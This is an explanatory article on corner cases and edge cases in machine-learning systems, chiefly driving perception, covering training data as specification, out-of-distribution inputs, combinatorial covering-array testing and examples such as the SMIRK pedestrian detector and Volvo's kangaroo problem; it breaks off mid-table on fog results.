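# Corner cases and edge cases in machine learning, and why people and models find different things new

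## How a learned model is trained, used and tested

Machine learning is a way of building software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. These systems read X-rays, answer questions and help drive cars. They tend to do well in situations that were common in their examples and less well in rare ones. Engineers call the rare situations that worry them corner cases or edge cases. Usage varies, but under the definitions that distinguish the terms most sharply, a corner case is a rare combination of conditions that are each ordinary, such as a low sun over an icy road, while an edge case is a situation that unexpectedly exposes a defect in a particular system.

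Edge cases are a difficult subject because they may not look odd to anyone. The questions are which rare situations matter to a given system and whether a person can recognise them by looking.

### A pedestrian detector from start to finish

Most of the research comes from automated driving. A small, well-documented example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its requirements, code and test results in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK has a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a learned model that detects only pedestrians. If the model detects one and the image passes two further checks, the car brakes.

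Training such a model starts with labelled examples. Here, each example is an image with a label, the rectangle that just encloses the pedestrian. The simulator supplied the exact position of every figure, so a script could draw the rectangles. For real photographs, people usually draw them by hand.

The model itself is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Pixel values go in. Rectangles come out, each with a score between 0 and 1 that should be high where there is a pedestrian. At the start the parameters are arbitrary, and so are the rectangles. Training then searches for parameters that make the average error over the examples small:

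average error = (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n images, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the network's output, and L is a number that increases as the output gets further from the label. The training program takes a few images at a time (eight, in SMIRK), calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, and makes a small change in the direction that lowers it. It went through SMIRK's training images ten times. Every example has the same weight in the average, so a kind of situation that appears in 50 of 100,000 images has 1/2,000 of the total weight.

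The network computes many intermediate quantities between the pixels and the score. A feature is any property of an input that a model can use to predict. Nobody picks a network's features by hand. One might correspond to the outline of a leg, another to a patch of colour that no person would think to mention. The computer scientist Dietterich argued in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) that a network acquires only the features its training task requires.

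The developers must also set a threshold score above which the system treats a rectangle as a pedestrian. SMIRK's is 0.448. The system can then miss a real pedestrian who scores below the threshold, or raise a false alarm when something else scores above it, which may make the car brake unnecessarily. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Neither error is clearly safer. Borg and colleagues rated a miss as more severe, but the driver can still brake after a miss and has no chance to counteract a sudden emergency stop.

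To choose the threshold, the developers held back about a fifth of the development images, 27,843 in all, and looked for a value that kept false alarms to about one per thousand images. The finished model was then tested on a separate set of images that had not been used in training or tuning. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran a further round of tests on another set.

### Examples in place of a specification

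The radar part of SMIRK is conventional software. It passes the image on if the time to collision, assuming constant motion, is below four seconds. A tester can check this rule by feeding in 3.9 and 4.1 seconds, but the pedestrian model has no such rule to test against.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined how this affects ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety when components malfunction. The standard assumes that developers begin with complete safety requirements, refine them step by step into code, and verify each step against the one before. They argue that pedestrian recognition is hard to specify this way. People recognise pedestrians easily, but rules capture such categories only in part, and the rest has to come from examples. They calculate that only about half of the verification and testing methods the standard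 recommends still apply without a specification, even on the generous assumption that engineers can interpret the model's inner workings.

Training data stands in for the missing specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats it as a "large indirect part of the design specification". Dietterich goes further, saying that the training data is the only explicit specification of correctness. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set is not an adequate substitute, because a specification covers endlessly many cases and a training set is always incomplete. It may also contain too few dangerous cases, since these are often rare. These views don't conflict, because the data does serve as a specification, but a poor one.

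Machine learning can have requirements, so the safety engineer Koopman (2018) went a little too far in *Software Risk and Autonomy* by listing "no requirements" among its properties. Borg and colleagues wrote many, including 93% accuracy on pedestrians within 80 metres, whatever their size or appearance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a manual for arguing that a learned component is safe, gives the example that no rectangle drawn around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that holds the whole pedestrian. A tester can measure whether a model meets these requirements, but they all assume that somebody already knows which things are pedestrians, and the model can learn this only from its examples. AMLAS uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what their explicit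 requirements cover.

SMIRK's false alarms show how a gap in the data becomes a gap in a learned model's specification. A simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, and the only object other than a pedestrian in the development data was a cylinder. The test set had cones and spheres instead. Within 80 metres, the model raised 444 false alarms on 105,588 images, a rate of 0.42% against a permitted 0.1%, and nearly all of them were for cones and spheres. The code was correct, but the data had never included a cone or sphere as an example of something that is not a pedestrian, and nothing else in the model's construction supplied that information.

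### Inputs unlike the training data

The same model did far better with people. The test set had two human figures that were absent from the training images, and the model missed only 191 of 135,139 pedestrians. Doing well on new inputs like these is called generalisation. The training distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in the data a model learned from. Dietterich stresses that learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for new inputs from that same distribution. An input with almost no probability under it is called out-of-distribution, and the model's error on it can be arbitrarily large.

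Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* illustrates this with a chart on which each point is a driving record and the axes are two measured properties of the drive. Records from dry days form one cluster and records from wet days another. Point A, between the clusters, might represent a damp road without puddles after the rain has stopped. Point B, far outside both clusters, represents a frozen or flooded road. At A, the model may treat the road as entirely dry or entirely wet, and the choice is arbitrary. At B, the model has no basis for any response but still produces an output, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in such cases.

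Point B is easier to detect than point A, which may lie close to the average of all the data and so pass a check for extreme values. Dietterich describes two more careful measures of novelty. One is the distance from the new input to the nearest training example. The other is −log P(x), where P is a probability density fitted to the training data, and it is large where training examples are sparse. Both measures flag B. Whether they flag A depends on how far apart the clusters are and how closely the fitted density follows the dip between them. Real images have many thousands of dimensions, and distance between raw pixels is of little use, so in practice both measures depend on the quality of the features used to compute them.

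Koopman points out that dry roads are sometimes slippery because of spilled oil or sand, a case the chart does not show. The data should represent such roads, but they are so rare that data collected from ordinary driving on dry days may contain none.

SMIRK checks for unfamiliar inputs with a second network, which compresses the part of the image around the suspected pedestrian and then reconstructs it. Since this network trained on the same images as the detector, a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unlike those images, and SMIRK then does not brake. The check rejected every cone and sphere in the test set, but in the independent round it also rejected people. Misses rose by 2,762, and 2,546 of these were images of one figure, a male construction worker, plausibly because nobody in the training images wore work clothes.

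### The conditions a system should handle

Borg and colleagues had listed male road workers among the people they expected SMIRK to encounter. Such lists consist of conditions, where a condition is one describable aspect of a situation, such as ice on the road or a low sun. The set of conditions in which a system should work is its operating domain. In driving, the usual term is "operational design domain". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed the system.

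SMIRK's operating domain is limited to a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Commercial systems need much longer descriptions of their operating domains. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft of the UN's technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley.

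An operating domain describes the conditions that designers intend a system to handle, which may not match its training distribution. For example, the construction worker was inside SMIRK's operating domain but absent from its training images. A vehicle may also meet conditions that its designers never meant it to handle. BSI (2023) uses a separate term, "target operational domain", for the conditions where a company actually deploys the vehicle.

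### What average accuracy hides

Developers often sum up a test by the model's accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. Suppose accuracy is 99.9% on 100,000 images, which leaves 100 errors. Half of those errors could come from one rare kind of situation that appears in only 50 images, with the model failing on every one. Fixing all 50 would raise accuracy to 99.95%, a change that is easy to overlook. An even rarer situation, one that occurs on average once in 100,000 images, has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in a random test set of that size.

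Something similar happened with SMIRK. In its first test, the model found 99.86% of all pedestrians, but only 78% of those in the 778 images where the pedestrian was entering or leaving the camera's view. Those images accounted for 169 of its 191 misses.

The same thing happens in medicine. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, re-examined a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by type and visibility. Detection fell to 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone, and to 90.0% on the 38 that were hard to see. Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups are small, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

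Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a system that can kill someone. The National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* quotes Dietterich, who points out that machine learning researchers usually focus on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

Reporting results separately for each rare kind of situation, as Borg and colleagues did for pedestrians at the edge of the picture, can reveal failures that an average hides, but only if someone has thought of that kind of situation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a list of subsets written in advance is limited by its writer's understanding. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes current practice as a comparison across recorded attributes, such as a patient's age and sex. If nobody recorded the attribute that matters, the failures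 stay hidden in the average.

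## Corner cases: rare combinations of ordinary conditions

Engineers can find some rare situations by listing the conditions a system should handle and combining them, rather than having to imagine each situation. Koopman, Kane and Black define corner cases as "combinations of normal operational parameters" in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019). Their example is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers of a driving system should expect each of these conditions, but the combination may be rare.

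Taken literally, their definition also covers a dry road on a clear day, since that too combines normal conditions. The definition must also require the combination to be rare, or ordinary driving would count as a corner case. To apply it, an engineer needs a list of conditions, an operating domain that includes each one, and a rough idea of how often they occur together.

### Edges and corners

The term "corner case" comes from geometry. If a loudspeaker has two controls, volume and bass, and one is plotted against the other, the possible settings fill a square. Full volume, whatever the bass, is an edge of the square, and full volume with full bass is a corner. If the sound distorts only at that corner, a tester who turns up each control on its own will never hear the fault.

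With three variables, the square becomes a box. One variable at its limit is then strictly a face of the box, but engineers still call it an "edge". Each variable has a minimum and a maximum, so n variables give 2ⁿ corners, which is 4 for two variables, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Chip makers still use "corner" literally. They make trial batches at the extremes of the manufacturing process, for instance with one type of transistor fast and the other slow, and check that the circuit works.

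Under the definition above, a corner case may lie anywhere in the box, even near the middle, as long as few drives have that combination of conditions. The conditions don't have to be extreme. Traffic can be heavy without being the heaviest possible, and the sun can be low without touching the horizon. Someone who tests only the 2ⁿ geometric corners can miss such a case.

### How often a combination occurs

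Suppose, with invented figures, that the road is icy in 2% of driving minutes, the sun is low in 5%, traffic is heavy in 10%, and a pedestrian is in the roadway in 0.5%. If the four are independent, meaning that none of them makes any other more or less likely, the share of minutes with all four is the product:

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.0000005

That is 5 minutes in 10 million. A person who drives for an hour a day would meet the combination about once in 91 years. But 10,000 driverless taxis, each driving ten hours a day, together drive 6 million minutes a day, so they would meet it about three times a day.

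The four conditions are unlikely to be independent, though. Ice forms in winter, when the sun stays low for more of the day. Let a low sun be three times as likely when the road is icy, so 15% instead of 5%, and the fleet meets the combination about nine times a day. In general the calculation needs conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given":

P(all four) = P(ice) × P(sun | ice) × P(traffic | ice, sun) × P(pedestrian | ice, sun, traffic)

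Other correlations may lower the result. For example, people might stay indoors when the pavements are icy, which would reduce the last factor. The separate rates don't show whether this happens, and the last factor is hard to estimate directly. If the conditions were independent and had their original rates, a million recorded minutes would include only about 100 with ice, a low sun and heavy traffic, and a pedestrian would be in the roadway in perhaps one of those, or none.

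An average per day can also mislead. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that exceptional events don't arrive independently across a fleet, because a storm, for example, affects every vehicle in the area. Suppose the whole fleet works in one city, and the 2% of its minutes that are icy all fall on about seven days a year. Then the fleet meets the combination about 150 times on each of those days and never on the others, even if ice has no effect on the other three conditions. The rarity of a combination therefore depends on how its conditions correlate and on how much, where and when the fleet drives.

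### Counting combinations

Real descriptions of an operating domain have many more than four conditions. With 20 conditions that can each take 4 values, such as dry, damp, wet and icy for the road surface, there are 4²⁰ full combinations, about 1.1 trillion. The fleet of 10,000 taxis would need around 500 years to drive that many minutes. Having so many combinations makes it hard to define "rare" as well as to test the system. At that level of detail, much ordinary driving would count as a rare combination, so the concept is useful only for combinations of a few conditions.

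Small combinations are also far less numerous. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to choose two of the 20 conditions, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 3,040 pairs in total. In general, k conditions with v values each give

C(k, t) × vᵗ

combinations of t values, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions from k. For triples, with t = 3, the total is 72,960.

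A tester can try all 3,040 pairs in far fewer than 3,040 scenarios, because each scenario has a value for each of the 20 conditions and so contains 190 pairs. If no pair occurred twice, 3,040 / 190 = 16 scenarios would be enough. Some repetition is unavoidable with this many conditions, so the tester needs more than 16. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each. It has 10²⁰ full combinations, but one software tool covered all the pairs in 180 tests.

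### Covering arrays

Pairwise testing tests every pair of values at least once, and t-way testing does the same for every combination of t values. The tester plans the tests in a table called a covering array, with one row for each test and one column for each condition. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines a covering array as a table in which, for any t columns, every possible combination of values occurs in at least one row.

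The icy road example is small enough to work through by hand. Let each of its four conditions be simply present or absent. There are 16 full combinations. There are also 6 pairs of conditions, each with 4 possible settings (both present, both absent, or either one alone), which makes 24 pairs of values. Five scenarios cover them all:

| Scenario | Icy road | Low sun | Heavy traffic | Pedestrian |
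|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Scenario 1 has none of the four conditions, and each later scenario leaves out only one, a different one each time. Each of the six pairs of conditions therefore appears in all four combinations. For icy road and low sun, for example, scenario 1 has neither, scenario 2 has only the sun, scenario 3 has only the ice, and scenarios 4 and 5 have both.

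None of the five scenarios contains all four conditions, so a car that fails only when ice, sun, traffic and a pedestrian coincide passes every test in the table. Three-way testing, which takes eight scenarios, may also miss this failure. The eight scenarios with an odd number of conditions present cover every combination of values for any three conditions, but none of them contains all four conditions. Covering every combination of the four takes all 16 scenarios.

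The saving grows with the number of conditions. Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite* prints arrays for five yes/no variables that cover all pairs in 6 rows and all triples in 11, compared with 32 rows for every combination. Finding the smallest possible array is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every large case, so practical tools produce arrays that are nearly as small. They can also leave out impossible combinations, which are common in driving, such as a low sun at midnight.

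### How many conditions a software failure needs

Whether it is enough to test small combinations of conditions depends on how many conditions it takes to make a system fail. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted the conditions needed to reproduce each failure in a set of reports. For example, the count is two if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes.

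Their paper combines several sets of data. An earlier review had covered 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. In those 109, testing all pairs of conditions would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The paper added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, where a few conditions were also enough to trigger the errors.

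NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two conditions cause most failures, and combinations of three or more cause progressively fewer. It recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations, because testing pairs alone misses too much. On the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, for example, pairwise tests found over 80% of two classes of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

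The evidence is good, but it may undercount complicated failures. Two thirds of the medical recalls lacked enough detail to be included, and a failure that needs many conditions is presumably harder to reproduce and describe than a simple one. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a list of six studies, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". A later page, NIST's *Our Research Program*, makes the stronger claim that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables.

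Dangerous failures don't always need exotic combinations of conditions. Kuhn and his co-authors found that bugs in released products were easier to trigger than bugs in software still under development, which they note is counterintuitive because testers have already removed the easy ones. Some famous disasters needed only one condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which caused a numerical conversion in the software to fail. In the geometric picture, that single condition is an edge.

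Testing all small combinations is as good as testing everything only if no failure requires a larger combination, each variable has a few discrete values, and the software does not depend on complex sequences of events. Driving is a long sequence of events, and few of its variables are discrete. For a continuous variable such as the angle of the sun, testers divide the range into classes and assume that the software treats all values in a class alike.

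### Combinations and learned models

Testing a combination of conditions once is probably not enough for a learned model. Conventional code branches on conditions. In one of NIST's examples, a fault appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, and a test that meets both conditions finds it. A neural network has no branch for ice or a low sun. "Icy road" describes a vast number of different pixel patterns, so a model can pass a test with one icy road and fail with another.

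Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that measuring how much of the code a test has run, which is standard practice for critical software, doesn't suit neural networks. Tests can run all of the code and still reveal little about how the network responds to rare inputs. They also describe accidents to which several conditions contributed, including one in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

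Many conventional faults are deterministic, so a test set needs to contain the right combination only once to expose them (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A model, however, learns from repetition, so a single occurrence in the training data may not change its behaviour, and a covering array guarantees only one. With the invented independent rates, a million minutes of ordinary driving would contain about 1,000 with ice and a low sun, but probably none with all four conditions. A model could learn every pair well from that data without a single example of all four together.

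The effects of evening out the counts of combinations are hard to predict. In a pilot study on one open data set, with several classical learning algorithms, Lanus and colleagues found that performance could rise or fall as the counts became more uneven. Adding more data did not reliably remove the effect, and standard methods for ranking the importance of features did not predict it. An earlier paper by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, uses combinations more modestly, to compare what two data sets cover. An engineer could use this method to look for combinations that occur on the road but are missing from the training data.

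The best evidence so far on whether learned models follow the interaction rule when they fail comes from artificial changes to images and text, and it is mixed.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) found that a model's accuracy under small combinations of input changes predicts its accuracy under larger ones fairly well on average. Their tool measures accuracy after changes such as blur, contrast and scaling, each at a level from 0 (no change) to 5. Three such changes give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings, of which 125 involve all three changes at once. If the changes act independently, accuracies multiply, so accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under the separate changes would mean 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. Often nobody knows in advance whether the changes are independent, so the tool runs tests with one and two changes and trains a second model on the results to predict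 accuracy under larger combinations. Across five image and language tasks, the aggregate error of these predictions for three and four simultaneous changes was below 7%.

That is an error in average accuracy, which can hide much of what happens to individual inputs. Wan and Wang (2026) tracked each input separately in *M3-Test*. They gave four small models 1,500 questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, including blur and compression, and each question in five ways, including typing errors and stray capitals, with every alteration at four strengths. This made 40 tests per question with one change and 400 with a change to both the photograph and the wording.

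Two versions of the Qwen model answered 540 and 658 of the questions correctly both in their original form and in all 40 single-change tests. On those questions, fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed, but 29% and 26% of the questions, respectively, failed at least one. In one case, the model correctly answered "black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

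Little of this is due to chance, since about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passes turned into failures. The grading was a little less reliable. They checked 71 failures by hand and upheld 57 after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones might have fewer such gaps.

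The same experiment tests the older, geometric idea of a corner. In 25 of the 400 joint tests, both changes are at full strength. Among questions that passed all 25, 14% and 11% still failed at least one milder combination. This is partly because the researchers generated each strength separately, so a full-strength question has typing errors in different places, not just more of them. Nobody lists the exact letters that change as a condition, but they seem to affect the model's answers.

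Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing a small number of joint tests. For the covering arrays, they treated the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the text change as four conditions, which 25 tests can cover pairwise. The results for the two Qwen models were:

| How the 25 joint tests were chosen | Share of vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% and 44% |
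| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% and 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% and 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed | 80% and 80% |

Pairwise coverage beat random choice but missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. Knowing where other models had failed was a much better guide than covering the list of conditions evenly.

The number of conditions a failure needs depends on how the tester describes the input, so this experiment doesn't establish that learned models break the interaction rule. Every failure in it involves one change to the photograph and one to the question. If "light blur" is a single value and "moderate typing errors" is another, each failure needs only two conditions, and pairwise testing means running all 400 joint tests. If type and strength are separate conditions, as in the 25-test arrays, the same failure can need four. In conventional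 software, the program's own variables supply a natural description, so it makes sense to report that failures need at most six of them. Testers of a learned model have to invent the description, and the model may depend on details the description leaves out.

### What the definition leaves out

People choose the columns of a covering array. Madala and Do note in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that a pedestrian alone has many attributes, including the type and colour of clothing, and that engineers can easily overlook some of them. One example is work clothes, which were missing from SMIRK's training images. An array with columns for the pedestrian's distance, speed and direction could cover every combination of the three and never include a high-visibility jacket.

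The definition also doesn't mention the system's behaviour. Two cars with different software meet the same corner case when they reach the same icy junction under the same low sun, even if one brakes in time and the other does not. If a system copes with the combination without special design work, Koopman, Kane and Black do not count it as an edge case. Madala and Do observe that a learned model may give the correct output in a situation its engineers never considered. It may also fail in one they would call routine. A list of corner cases groups situations in ways that people find natural, and it doesn't show which combinations, if any, will make a particular system fail.

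## Edge cases: situations that expose an unanticipated defect

Edge cases, unlike corner cases, depend on how a particular system behaves. Koopman, Kane and Black describe an edge case as a rare situation that "still needs specific design attention" before a system can handle it safely. The designers have not allowed for it, but it will occur often enough to cause trouble once a full fleet is on the road. After engineers identify and handle the situation, it is no longer an edge case. Their general test is whether the situation "unexpectedly activates a requirements, design, or implementation defect in the system".

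### Rare for a car, frequent for a fleet

A rare situation can be an edge case for a large company but not for a small one, even if both run the same software. The fleet of 10,000 taxis would meet a situation that occurs once in a billion minutes of driving about twice a year, while a company with ten cars will probably never meet it.

Koopman wrote in 2026 that risk matters more than frequency when lives are at stake, so engineers must deal with a rare event if it is severe enough. Two needless stops a year across a fleet might be tolerable, but two pedestrian deaths a year from a fault that engineers could have fixed would not be.

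There is also an upper limit on how often an edge case can occur. Koopman, Kane and Black expect ordinary design work to reveal even difficult combinations if they occur often. Those combinations need design attention, but they are not edge cases, because the engineers already know about them.

### Which situations need design attention

An unusual situation may need no design attention. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) gives an elephant on an American city street as an example of a novel object. If a car brakes for anything large in its path, its engineers don't need to have thought of elephants. By the 2019 definition, the elephant is not an edge case for that car.

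When a situation needs attention, the defect can be in the requirements, if nobody wrote down that the car must obey a worker's hand signals, or in the implementation, if a programmer typed the wrong number. Koopman, Kane and Black also include gaps in training data, which can cause a car's perception to fail in a light haze that people would hardly notice.

### Why an edge case needs a date

Koopman, Kane and Black apply the term "edge case" to situations that would have gone unhandled without a special effort to find them. This lets engineers identify edge cases they have fixed, even if a situation stops being an edge case once it is handled. For example, a team that finds such a situation in simulation and fixes the software before launch has removed an edge case, although no car failed on the road.

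Whether a situation is an edge case therefore depends on the system and the date, and often on the place. Koopman, Kane and Black note that the edge cases left over after normal design work can differ with the operating domain, the test plan and the season. Their examples include an icy road in a tropical climate, a combination the designers may have thought impossible.

Whether a situation is an edge case for a particular company also depends on chance. Suppose two companies use identical software and each records a million minutes of driving. A situation that arises on average once in a million minutes has a 63% chance of appearing in each company's recordings, and a 47% chance of appearing in only one company's. If that company fixes the problem, the situation is an edge case only for its competitor.

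### A kangaroo in mid-air

The best-known example of an edge case comes from Volvo. According to the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*, the company's 2017 models had a system that monitored the road for deer, elk and caribou. Volvo's technical manager in Australia said that a kangaroo in mid-air looked further away than it was, then looked closer when it landed. Koopman's 2020 post *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* explains that the system calculated distance on the assumption that an animal's feet are on the ground.

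A simple version of such an estimate needs only the height of the camera, h, and the angle θ by which the line from the camera to the animal's feet slopes downwards. On a flat road,

distance = h / tan θ

Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the kangaroo is 30 metres away. When the kangaroo's feet are on the road, tan θ is 1.5/30 and the formula correctly gives 30 metres. When its feet are half a metre off the road, the line from the camera to its feet drops only 1 metre over those 30 metres, so tan θ is 1/30 and the formula gives 45 metres. When the kangaroo lands, the estimate falls back to 30 metres, as if the animal had leapt 15 metres towards the car. Volvo's calculation was presumably more elaborate, but Just Auto's *Saving Skippy* confirms that it used the road surface as its reference.

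This had worked in Sweden because moose stay roughly level with the road. The Drive's *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* points out that testing on moose hid the weakness. A car that measured distance only by the time a radar echo takes to return would not have this defect.

Kangaroos are common in Australia, where they account for 80% of collisions with animals, and were rare only where Volvo had developed its system. Volvo also expected them. It sent a team to film them in 2015 because they are smaller than moose and move more erratically, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017). But Volvo seems not to have anticipated the trouble with their feet. An animal can therefore be common and expected and still expose an unexpected defect, which is a reason not to take the rarity clause too strictly.

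After 18 months of study, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos. Its engineers had identified the problem but not handled it, and Koopman, Kane and Black require both before a situation stops being an edge case. But their general test implies that it had already stopped being one, since a defect that everyone knows about can't be exposed unexpectedly. It seems clearer to call the problem a known defect once it has been identified, though it remains just as dangerous.

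### A hand on a stop sign

The kangaroo caused a perception error. Mistaking a loose tarpaulin for a person is another. *Coverage Driven Metrics* distinguishes these errors from edge cases in planning, where a car can recognise every object in a scene correctly and still decide to do the wrong thing.

Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set contains. If the pedestrian is resting a hand on a pole fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then drive on. If the pole is loose and a road worker is holding it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car that applies the ordinary rule for stop signs will handle the first case correctly but may drive into the roadworks in the second.

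The worker's clothing, visible roadworks or a detailed map might help the car tell the two scenes apart, but any of these may be missing. The roadworks, for example, may be out of sight round the corner. School crossings have similar problems. A stop paddle means "stay stopped" when someone holds it out but means nothing when it hangs at their side.

The kangaroo and the held sign fill two cells of a table that shows how corner cases and edge cases overlap. Each cell describes a situation together with the response of a particular car:

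| | Edge case | Not an edge case |
|---|---|---|
| **Corner case** | A worker holds a stop sign, and the car halts briefly and drives on, as it would at a fixed sign | Ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road, and the car brakes in time without special design work |
| **Not a corner case** | A kangaroo hops beside an Australian road, and the car's distance estimate depends on its feet being on the ground | A dry road on a clear day, and the car drives normally |

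Different software can move a situation to the other column but not to another row. A tester who worked through every corner case would find the held sign but might never encounter a kangaroo.

### Emergent effects

A rare combination of conditions that exposes a defect is in the top left cell, but Koopman, Kane and Black also require the combination to have some novelty that "produces an emergent effect with system behavior". An emergent effect is, roughly, one that the separate effects of the conditions don't account for.

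Many detectors compute an unbounded score and then convert it to a number between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a pedestrian in good conditions has an unbounded score of 4.0, and the system misses any pedestrian who scores below 0. An icy road lowers the score by 1, a low sun by 1.5 and heavy traffic by 1. With all three, the score is 4 − 1 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the system still detects the pedestrian.

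Now suppose that the low sun also reflects off the ice into the camera, which costs a further 2. This can happen only when both are present, so it appears as a product in the formula:

score = 4 − ice − 1.5 × sun − traffic − 2 × ice × sun

Each condition counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Conditions present | Score without reflection | Score with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Ice and traffic | 2.0 | 2.0 |
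| Sun and traffic | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ice and sun | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ice, sun and traffic | 0.5 | −1.5 |

With all three conditions, the score is now −1.5 and the system misses the pedestrian. Testing ice alone and sun alone would not have revealed this. Ice and sun together are enough to bring the score below zero, even without heavy traffic. Pairwise testing would therefore find the defect, because one of the five scenarios in the covering array for these conditions has ice, a low sun and a pedestrian but no heavy traffic.

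A model can also miss a pedestrian because several conditions each lower the score, even if none of them makes another worse. Suppose there is no reflection, but dark clothing lowers the starting score from 4 to 3. Ice, sun and traffic together then bring it down to −0.5, while any two of them leave it at 0.5 or higher. This failure is easier to calculate than the one caused by the reflection, but harder to find by testing pairs of conditions. The only one of the five scenarios that combines ice, sun and traffic has no pedestrian in it.

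On a strict reading of "emergent effect", the dark-clothed pedestrian is not an edge case. That reading has some merit, because engineers who measured how much each condition lowers the score could have added up the reductions and predicted the failure. But whether the reductions simply add depends on the scale. Scores are usually converted to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). On that scale, starting again from a score of 4, ice alone takes off 0.03 and sun alone 0.06, but the two together take off 0.16, even with no reflection. Effects that simply add in the original score therefore look like an interaction after conversion. A definition of edge cases should not depend on which scale an engineer uses.

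It is better to apply the general test of whether the engineers expected the system to miss this pedestrian. If they did not, the situation exposed an unanticipated defect and is an edge case, whether the effects added or multiplied. If they had worked out the combined effect beforehand, the defect was a known limitation.

### Fog and obstacles

Real networks also differ in how they respond to a combination, such as an obstacle in fog. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) compares two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, on road photographs with computer-generated fog added. The photographs come from a collection called Lost & Found, which contains obstacles such as lost cargo. Both networks label every pixel with a familiar category, such as road or car, and compute how uncertain each label is. High uncertainty should mark an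 unfamiliar kind of object.

The measure was the false-positive rate, the share of non-obstacle pixels whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The threshold was set separately for each network and level of fog so that it caught 95% of the obstacle pixels. A car that acted on many of these false positives might brake when there is no obstacle.

| Fog density | U3HS | Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 26.1% | 16.8% |
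| 0.005 | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| 0.01 | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 40.8% | 17.6% |

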